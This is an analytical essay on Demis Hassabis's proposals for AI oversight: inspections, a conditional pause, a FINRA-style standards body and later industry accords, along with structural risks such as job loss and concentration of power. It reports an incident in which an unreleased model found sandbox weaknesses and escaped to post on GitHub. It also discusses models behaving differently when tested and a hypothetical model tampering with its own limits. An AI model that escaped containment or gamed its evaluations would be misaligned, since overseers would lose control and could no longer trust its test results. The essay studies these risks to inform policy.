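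But chips are a much poorer guide to danger than uranium. The same data centre can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. The falling cost of training makes inspection harder still. If an inspectorate began by watching every training run that cost more than $100 million, it would have to lower the limit to $10 million after two years, and to $1 million after four, to catch models of the same ability. Each time it would have more sites to visit and more harmless projects to examine. Counting chips may therefore work for a few years, and best for the most advanced models, which are the ones Hassabis is most worried about losing control of.

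Counting models would work worse. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. For an open-weight model, the number of copies is unknown and doesn't matter much, since one is enough to do harm.

An inspector could instead test what a model can do. Hassabis suggested this in the Guardian interview, where he imagined 1,000 or even 10,000 tests that a model would have to pass to earn a safety Kitemark, the British mark for products that meet a standard. Tests address the danger directly, and they can cover misuse as well as loss of control. But test results need interpretation, unlike the measured weight of uranium, which both sides have to accept. If each of 10,000 tests wrongly flagged a harmless model one time in a thousand, the model would fail about ten of them, and someone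 would have to decide whether those failures mattered. Unlike uranium, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested, as the results for Gemini 4 Argon suggest.

Any inspection system would depend on countries letting inspectors in. Ho and colleagues warn that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of failure, a discouraging precedent for Hassabis, whose usual example of misuse is a biological or chemical weapon. They also see a problem of scope that nuclear inspectors never faced. Billions of people already use AI in some form, so an inspectorate would have to decide which systems to leave alone, even though a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

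An inspectorate of this kind would help most with loss of control and dangerous races between states, since both involve large developers that inspectors could find. It would do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reports that in talks with the heads of other laboratories that summer, Hassabis still likened the eventual international role of his proposed body to the IAEA's. But the flexible certification he asked for in Dublin that October, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026), is closer to his Kitemark than to counting nuclear material, because a sensible list of AI tests changes from year to year, while the danger of uranium stays the same.

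### The pause he would support

All three institutions would take time to build, and a pause in AI development could provide it. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company in the world were willing to join, so that regulation and society could catch up. He replied, "I think so," and then spoke of his dream of a CERN for AI. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

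Hassabis then said that a pause by one company, one nation "or even the West" would be no use unless the whole world agreed, "at least on some kind of minimum standards". He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Supporters of AI safety praised the answer online. Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other developers to agree soon. He has a point, because Hassabis can support a pause in principle and still release the next Gemini model on schedule as long as a single serious developer refuses to pause.

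Hassabis had raised the same condition in 2023, when he declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium because the whole world, including China, would have had to stop and nobody could have monitored it. He also argued that a long moratorium might make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving and far more people would be able to build powerful systems when it ended. The falling cost of training partly supports that objection, although an agreement could address it by limiting chips as well as models.

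His position also has some logic. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the companies as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. A promise to pause is then worthless without a way to punish anyone who breaks it.

Taken at his word, though, Hassabis described an easier problem. If he would pause once everyone else had, he would be giving up the chance to race ahead alone, and only doubt about the others is stopping him. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which the players need to be able to check on each other but don't need to be forced to pause. Doubt grows with the number of players. If ten other developers had to pause, and each was independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all ten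 would do so is only about 35%.

Nobody outside Google can tell which of the two problems Hassabis is in, because an executive who would secretly carry on while the others paused would give Chang the same answer. His condition is useful because it shows that the first thing to build is a way to verify a pause. That is another argument for starting early on an inspectorate, which he had put last in his list of institutions.

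The second half of his condition is much easier to meet than the first. "Minimum standards" could mean as little as shared tests before release, which would let development continue. He did not say whether he would pause in return for standards alone, or whether standards would make a pause unnecessary.

He was clearer about wanting slower progress. On another panel at Davos he said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace", so that society could get the change right, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Before the meeting, when discussing shortages of components such as memory chips, he had told Semafor that it might be a good thing if progress was not as fast (*Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). A shortage comes close to meeting his condition, since it slows everyone at once and needs no treaty. But it ends when the factories catch up, and it does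 the most harm to companies with less money than Google.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the same Davos meeting that the multilateral institutions countries like his relied on were under threat. Transformer concluded that the executives were asking for help from an international order that was falling apart.

Six months later, staff at several AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "pace" AI development, especially if systems began to design their own successors faster than people could understand them. A pause would need such tools, but the signatories did not call on any company to slow down immediately, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further and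 said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

By then Hassabis was no longer waiting for global agreement. That July he proposed a body led by the United States alone. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the body as able to slow the industry if needed.

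## The 2026 proposal for a US standards body

In his essay of 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis proposed a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He was fairly specific about how the body would test AI models, but vague about what would happen to a model that performed poorly.

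### What Hassabis asked for

The AI industry would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis wanted a large budget so that the body could attract world-class engineers and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members, including Turing Award winners, would hold the majority, and that industry and government would also have seats. His essay does not mention this majority, and its wording would also allow a board on which companies could outvote everyone else.

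A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The body would choose the benchmarks and update them, perhaps every quarter. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, keep its computers secure, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, and Hassabis expected this exemption to cover start-ups and universities. The same rules could apply to foreign and open models.

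If the thresholds rise with the best models, dangerous models could become exempt. Suppose that in 2026 a model needs a score of 70 to count as frontier, and that 70 is also roughly where models become useful for serious cyberattacks. By 2028 the best models are far better and the threshold is 90. A start-up then publishes an open-weight model that scores 75. It is exempt, although it is more dangerous than a model the body had to examine two years earlier. Hassabis's warning about open models within 18 months concerns this kind of case. The body could avoid the problem by also keeping fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities, which the essay does not rule out.

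Frontier Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, read this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so sharing a model two days before launch would satisfy it.

The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also check whether agents try to get round their guardrails or show signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body would consult developers on the tests at first, but Hassabis wanted it eventually to write its own "held-out" tests, which developers do not see in advance. A company that has seen the tests can train its model on similar questions, and the model can then score well without being any safer.

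Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

### One model's route to release

A hypothetical American company, Northfield, finishes training a model called Larch in March and plans to release it in September. Northfield's engineers immediately start using Larch to write code and run experiments for the next model. Under Hassabis's plan, the reviewers would first see Larch in August.

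The company therefore uses Larch internally for five months, possibly giving it access to the code that trains its successor, before any outsider examines it. This is the largest gap in the plan. If Larch has the wrong goals, it could use those months to interfere with its own limits or those of the next model. Misuse could also start before that examination if a thief copied the weights in May.

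A review scheduled around a public release can miss problems that arise during internal testing, as an incident at OpenAI shows. Kahn's article, published a week after the essay, also covers OpenAI's account of the incident, which involved a powerful unreleased model. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, and one of them named GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the wider internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to reach GitHub and post the results. OpenAI caught the problem itself, paused its deployment of the model and built new safeguards.

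In August, someone has to decide whether Larch is a frontier model. Hassabis does not say who would run the qualifying benchmarks. He expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. That is plausible for a general chatbot but less so for a specialised biology model, which might score poorly on general problems and still contain a great deal of information about pathogens.

The length of the review matters. Suppose Larch has a serious jailbreak and the reviewers have a 10% chance of finding it on any given day. They will miss it about 4% of the time if they have the full 30 days, but about 59% of the time if Northfield gives them only five. More days would help less with misalignment, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well for the whole month.

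Suppose the reviewers find that Larch can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. While the scheme is voluntary, Northfield can still release the model on schedule. Hassabis does not say whether the body could publish its finding or would have to tell the government. Once the scheme is compulsory, Northfield cannot deploy Larch in the United States, but it could keep using the model internally or sell it in other countries. A foreign developer whose model failed the test could publish the weights abroad, and Americans could download them.

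A legislator could close part of this gap by defining "deployed" to include a company's use of its own model. As Hassabis wrote it, the plan is better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control, because most bad actors get access to a model only when it is released.

If Larch passes, Northfield would still have to work with the body on any critical weaknesses that appear later, though this would do little for an open-weight model.

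### How FINRA works and what its record shows

A brokerage that deals with the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Its members pay for it, and the SEC oversees it and has to approve most changes to its rules. The advantage is that people who know the industry do the detailed work at the industry's expense, while a public authority can overrule them.

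FINRA's record is mixed at best. Kahn reports that Massachusetts senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers say it has done little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

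His point is that neglecting compliance can cost a firm less than doing it properly. If proper compliance costs $10 million a year, and neglect carries a one in three chance of a $15 million fine, neglect costs $5 million on average. An AI body whose only penalty was fines would have the same weakness against companies with revenues in the tens of billions. Keeping a model off the American market is a much heavier penalty, so Hassabis's compulsory stage would be a stronger deterrent than most of what FINRA does.

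The most specific evidence comes from FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found that FINRA labeled no brokerages in the first year it had this power. Using public records of complaints and past discipline, SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought should have been labeled. Its count isn't neutral, because firms like it can benefit from disputes with brokers. But FINRA's not using the label at all that year suggests that giving an AI body the authority to act would not be enough to make it act.

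An AI body would also be in a weaker position than FINRA. Thousands of brokerages share FINRA's costs, so losing one makes little difference to its budget. If five AI companies each paid a fifth of the Standards Body's budget, any of them could cut it by 20% by leaving a voluntary scheme. FINRA can also do much of its work after harm has occurred, because an investor who loses money to a dishonest broker can often be compensated, but nobody can compensate for a pandemic in that way.

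### The objections, and how far Hassabis can answer them

Critics mainly object that the companies under review would pay the reviewers. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said self-regulation was "not viable" and would necessarily create conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap".

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and two colleagues compare the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that was too strict could lose their business.

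A board with an independent majority is a partial answer. FINRA already requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but Nguyen and his colleagues point out that members who represent the public can acquire interests of their own over time. They suggest instead that neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies pay for shared testing equipment. This seems a better safeguard than relying on the board alone, because a company could withhold its contribution without affecting the standards. It would cost taxpayers or charities money, though, and Kahn thinks the plan appeals to the White House partly because it promises no public spending.

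Capture could also happen through the rules themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups do not. The exemption Hassabis proposed would spare small developers these costs only until their models could compete with Google's. But the same rules could also delay Google's own releases, and Hassabis made the proposal when Google's flagship model was already late.

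Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, accepted the practical argument for a voluntary start, but said the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory scheme, along with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. The plan does lack such a roadmap. Hassabis says the scheme should become compulsory when the tests prove "effective and robust", but not who would decide that or by when. Companies that preferred the voluntary version could argue indefinitely that the tests weren't ready, and Nguyen and his colleagues say there is still no settled science of testing frontier models. A fixed date would address Bengio's objection, but it might make weak tests compulsory.

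Nguyen and his colleagues note that outside testers currently see a model only if the company agrees, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An independent board can't do much if companies decide what it sees. But giving it more access would also make it a more attractive target for spies, who could steal unreleased models from every major developer by breaking into one organisation.

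Kahn raises the limit that is hardest to remove, which is that the body could not regulate a model that a foreign government builds for its own army, however dangerous the model was. Control over the American market gives the body some influence over foreign companies that want American customers, but a government building a model for its army doesn't need them. Other countries might rely on the body's standards if they were strict enough, as many already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. Hassabis counts rogue nations among his bad actors, so the lack of control over foreign military models is a gap in his case on misuse as well as on loss of control. He could reply that no American regulator could reach such models, and that the essay calls the body a starting point for shared international standards.

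### What its supporters liked

Several of Hassabis's competitors welcomed the proposal. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would control powerful AI, thought it "a good starting point for discussions". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards for policy.

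Some of this praise is noncommittal, since Altman and Musk could call the plan thoughtful and still oppose every detail. Rivals' approval makes it less likely that Hassabis designed the body to favour Google over other large developers. But nearly all of these people run or finance large developers, so their approval does not resolve the worry that the body would favour large developers over small ones.

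Support from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, is more informative because he has generally opposed technology regulation. He thought an industry body had merit and was better than direct government regulation. The best argument for Hassabis's design is probably that companies could begin testing without waiting for Congress, testers could change the tests every quarter, and an administration hostile to licensing might tolerate the result. Kahn criticised the FINRA model at length but still concluded that it might be the closest thing to regulation available under this administration.

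### The power to slow the industry

Hassabis writes that the body's role could expand if the situation became serious enough, perhaps as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". The rest of the plan concerns release, so only this clause covers the work companies do beforehand. It would also give him a way to check whether other developers were keeping to a pause, which was the condition he had set at Davos in January.

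Hassabis does not tell companies who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence that decision would require or how long the slowdown would last. The word "coordinating" in the clause suggests that a company could refuse. The body might not learn of a dangerous development in time, since the plan gives it no right to inspect a model before the company submits it.

The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body funded by AI developers could ever tell them to stop. It might if they all already wanted to slow down, but probably not if one were clearly ahead.

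Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) notes that the essay followed "Plan A", a blueprint by some influential researchers for delaying superintelligence through international coordination. Hassabis asked for much less than the researchers, who wanted governments to plan for a delay. He proposed a body that could arrange one if necessary.

Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking it, even if they do so for safety. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress and asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Musk publicly endorsed his call to slow down. But Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought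 exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. A body with a mandate from Congress would face less legal risk than companies making a private agreement.

### Why Washington

Hassabis had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials before he published it. In June, the US government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily disabled both and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He was already lobbying for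 the plan, so the episode probably did more to strengthen his argument than to give him the idea.

The government had shown that it could stop a model overnight, so a company that opposed all regulation might now face improvised regulation. A standing body with published tests would be more predictable, for Google as much as for Anthropic. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* adds that Washington was already pressing developers to submit models a month before release. Hassabis's proposed 30-day period would therefore have made this informal demand routine.

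The government's own testing center was also somewhat unstable. Chris Fall, director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned in July after about three months in the job. An industry-funded body could pay staff more than the civil service does and might be less exposed to disputes between departments.

Because Hassabis's proposal started in Washington, it could rely on control over access to a market that developers want, which his earlier proposals for an IPCC, a CERN and an IAEA for AI lacked. It also needed no treaty. The drawback is weaker legitimacy abroad. Nguyen and his colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before letting an American, industry-funded body set international standards. China had called for a global AI organisation open to every country. Hassabis's plan could become international only if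 other governments chose to adopt rules they had not helped to write.

Amodei instead proposed a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models from its first day. This would avoid Bengio's problem because there would be no voluntary stage, and the agency would not have to depend on the companies for its budget. But creating it would probably require an act of Congress, and officials had just used a blocking power without clear rules when they froze Anthropic's models. Hassabis's plan was easier to start, but Amodei's is stronger if Congress acts quickly and the agency hires good engineers.

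### From the Treasury plan to the White House accord

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a very similar plan. *US considers Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. Kahn explains the choice of the SEC by noting that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them.

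The plan made no further public progress. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House met Google and other leading companies early in August about its rules for frontier models, but kept the rulebook private. In September a coalition of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

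李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology site The Information, reports that officials had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Bessent told a congressional committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

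OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead on their own with plans for a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) says they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

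SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to CAISI. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although Hassabis had wanted the same rules for open and closed models. Leaving out the government also removes the reason for using FINRA as a model, because a self-regulatory body can be trusted more than a trade association mainly when a public authority can overrule it.

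On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*. Each company is expected to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal obligations, although its measures could later become law.

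| | Hassabis's essay | SAFA, as planned | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | Federal | None | None with legal force |
| Who examines the models | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Undecided | The company and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| When | Up to 30 days before release | Before release; other details open | During training and deployment |
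| If a model fails | Eventually, no deployment in the US | Not settled | The company is expected to fix the problem |

The accord improves on the essay in one respect, because its controls apply while a company is still training a model. In the imaginary case, Northfield would have to watch Larch from the start and make sure it did not break into other systems. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. If Northfield can choose its own auditor, the comparison with credit ratings fits the accord even better than it fits Hassabis's proposed standards body.

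OpenAI's experience in November gives some idea of what outside scrutiny under the accord may look like. Citing its commitments, the company gave assessors from four organisations access to its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would see some unreleased models, source code and training data, and that one of them, METR, would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This goes well beyond a 30-day review, but Altman had promised "employee-like access". The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI said that no standards for this kind of work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

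The government created new bodies that autumn, but none does the job Hassabis described. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Ferguson among its members. The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate enforcement against foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI. It pursues offenders after they have broken the law and has no role in testing models.

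Hassabis had wanted his proposed body running before the end of the year. By the start of December, the companies had not announced that SAFA was operating. Meanwhile, Australia said on 10 November that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models, rapid reporting of incidents and a regulator to enforce both, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government had not yet published a bill or decided which models the law would cover.

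Later that month, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, the United States and China had not signed the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

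## Risks the two-risk framing leaves out

Filters, containment and the Standards Body are meant to stop a person who misuses a model or a model that escapes control. AI can also do harm when nobody misuses it and it stays under control. Suppose the five largest banks in a country buy the same model to assess mortgage applications. It works as advertised and makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. But it turns down the same few thousand people at every bank, and those people, who could once have tried another lender, can no longer buy a home.

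### The 2019 argument about structural risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that harm that comes from the incentives and circumstances in which people act needs a separate way of thinking, which they called a structural perspective. Dafoe, who then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, later joined DeepMind.

Most people in the field at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Accidents included any harm caused by a system's unintended behavior, such as a self-driving car crash, so the term was broader than what Hassabis means by loss of control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. Governments that look only at that step will punish culprits and write guidelines for engineers, and may miss better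 chances to intervene earlier.

Their historical example was the First World War. According to one prominent account, Europe's railways helped cause it because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, but if the account is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended.

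AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. AI could help a rival find the submarines and mobile missiles that make retaliation possible. A government that feared losing them might fire first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. No AI system would need to take part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this was.

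Incentives also affect how companies build AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian after the company's engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

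One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would remain if a single person or company behaved better. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without enough testing, the chance that at least one does so is about 41%. If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the overall chance falls only to about 34%. A rule that halves each developer's chance lowers the overall chance to about 23%.

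The categories overlap. The Uber crash was an accident, but it also had structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to use the structural perspective alongside the other two. By their argument, Hassabis would need to explain what pushes people towards misuse and carelessness, and adding a third item to his list would not be enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability such as invented facts. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own informed choices. Hassabis's two risks therefore cover most of the malicious use category, part of the malfunctions category and none of the systemic one. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety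 paper also listed structural risks but set them aside.

### What Hassabis has said about each

The table shows how much attention Hassabis has given to several dangers other than misuse and loss of control. "Absent" means he did not raise the danger in his July 2026 essay or in the reported interviews where he named those two as the main risks.

| Danger | Treatment | Where he discussed it |
|---|---|---|
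| Job loss | Mentioned in passing, but repeatedly | CNN, June 2025; Davos, January 2026 |
| Commercial and geopolitical race | Argued at length, as a cause of other risks | Interviews since February 2025; July 2026 essay |
| Concentration of power | Absent | None |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Absent, although he asks related questions | July 2026 essay |
| Deepfakes | Mentioned in passing | July 2026 essay, on watermarks |
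| Bias | Absent | None |

### Jobs

When CNN asked Hassabis about jobs in June 2025, he compared AI with earlier technologies such as the internet. Eadicicco and Stewart report that he expected huge changes but said that "new, even better jobs" usually replace some of those that disappear. He added, "We'll see if that happens this time." He also thought society would need a way to distribute the extra wealth that AI produces.

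His own forecast of a century of change in about a decade weakens the comparison. When change takes a century, much of the adjustment falls on people who have not yet chosen a trade. If it takes ten years, someone who is 45 at the start would live through all of it before retiring. New jobs could eventually outnumber the old ones but arrive too late for that worker.

Hassabis sounded more concerned at Davos in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026), he said entry-level jobs and internships could suffer that year and that he was already noticing this at DeepMind. He still thought new and perhaps more meaningful jobs could appear in the near term. He criticised governments and economists for failing to grasp the scale of what was coming.

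The loss of junior jobs is an example of a structural problem. A law firm that replaces its trainees with an AI system saves money immediately. It will need experienced lawyers in ten years, but it can hope to hire people trained by other firms. If every firm reasons this way, there will be nobody to hire. This is neither misuse nor loss of control, the two risks Hassabis names, because no firm has acted maliciously and the software works.

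Shortly before Hassabis published his essay, a prominent group of AI researchers and economists signed a letter about the consequences of massive job losses. The Decoder notes that he did not sign it, although his views sounded similar. That proves little, since people decline to sign letters for many reasons. In the essay, Hassabis asked what new economic models would help everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world" and left the answer to society.

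In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, whose subjects range from safety to "giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Hassabis, by then chair, wrote its introductory essay with Shane Legg and James Manyika. Another essay on the institute's website, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates eleven policies for managing economic disruption, so the company's researchers have covered that subject at much greater length than Hassabis has.

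### The race

Hassabis has been much more direct about competition. In the July essay he described "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He was confident people could handle the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time and space, but wrote that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* read this as a warning that the race was making the risks worse.

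This is a structural argument, although it isn't called one. It explains why a laboratory might release a model too early even if everyone there would prefer to wait.

Hassabis told Semafor in January 2026 that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some of their research as openly as before, which he called "a shame" but understandable. If a company also keeps quiet about a safety problem, its competitors may have to discover it for themselves.

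The history of the main laboratories supports the structural view. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, described it in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mounk. Hassabis and Legg met at a safety lecture before founding DeepMind in 2010. In 2015, Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed how OpenAI could be safer than DeepMind, and a group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had long said that AI terrified him, later started xAI.

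Each founder's concern about safety may have been sincere, but each new laboratory gave the others another competitor. Mallaby attributes the pattern to human nature, saying that people have always accepted some risk in return for new technology. That may explain why people build AI, but competition better explains why they are in a hurry.

If the pre-release tests Hassabis proposes were compulsory for every developer, none could get ahead by skipping them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend this kind of remedy, in which everyone changes their behaviour together. But the tests would deal with only part of the problem, because they would not reduce the reward for being first to AGI.

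### Concentration of power

If AGI is as powerful as Hassabis expects, whoever controls it could have more influence than most governments. He usually discusses its misuse by criminals and hostile states, but does not discuss the possibility that a company or an elected government could acquire this power legally and then be too strong for anyone to challenge.

AI may favour large companies, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned as one route to this outcome. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. A company with 500 million users has to recover $2 from each, while one with 5 million has to recover $200. Without cheating anyone, the larger company can charge less, attract more users and spend more on its next model.

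Two of Hassabis's rivals have raised concerns about concentrated power. In February 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few companies and people were gaining, which he thought had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Gupta, *AI power concentrated in too few hands 'almost by accident'*). Sam Altman expressed a similar fear that August (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Both men are still building frontier models, so an executive who names the danger will not necessarily do much about it.

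Hassabis comes closest to addressing who controls AI when he writes that everyone should have access to AI's opportunities and benefit from them. Sharing those gains would not necessarily share control, since a company could pay every citizen a generous dividend and still decide alone what its systems may do.

Leaving out concentration of power matters because a remedy for misuse can make it worse. Restricting access to the most capable models leaves them in fewer hands, while publishing the weights would also give them to bad actors. Hassabis can reasonably judge that a pandemic is the worse danger, but a reader who hears only about misuse and loss of control may not realise there is a trade-off.

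### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose influence over their own affairs without any AI system resisting them. Imagine a town council that asks an AI system to draft its budget. In the first year the councillors check every line and find the draft excellent. By the fifth they read only the summary, and by the tenth nobody on the staff knows how to write a budget. The council can still switch the system off, but then nobody could write the budget. If most institutions did the same, people would still formally be in charge but would decide very little.

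This differs from the loss of control that worries Hassabis, because the council's system does what the councillors ask. A perfect off switch would not help them, and better alignment might speed up the process by giving them less reason to check.

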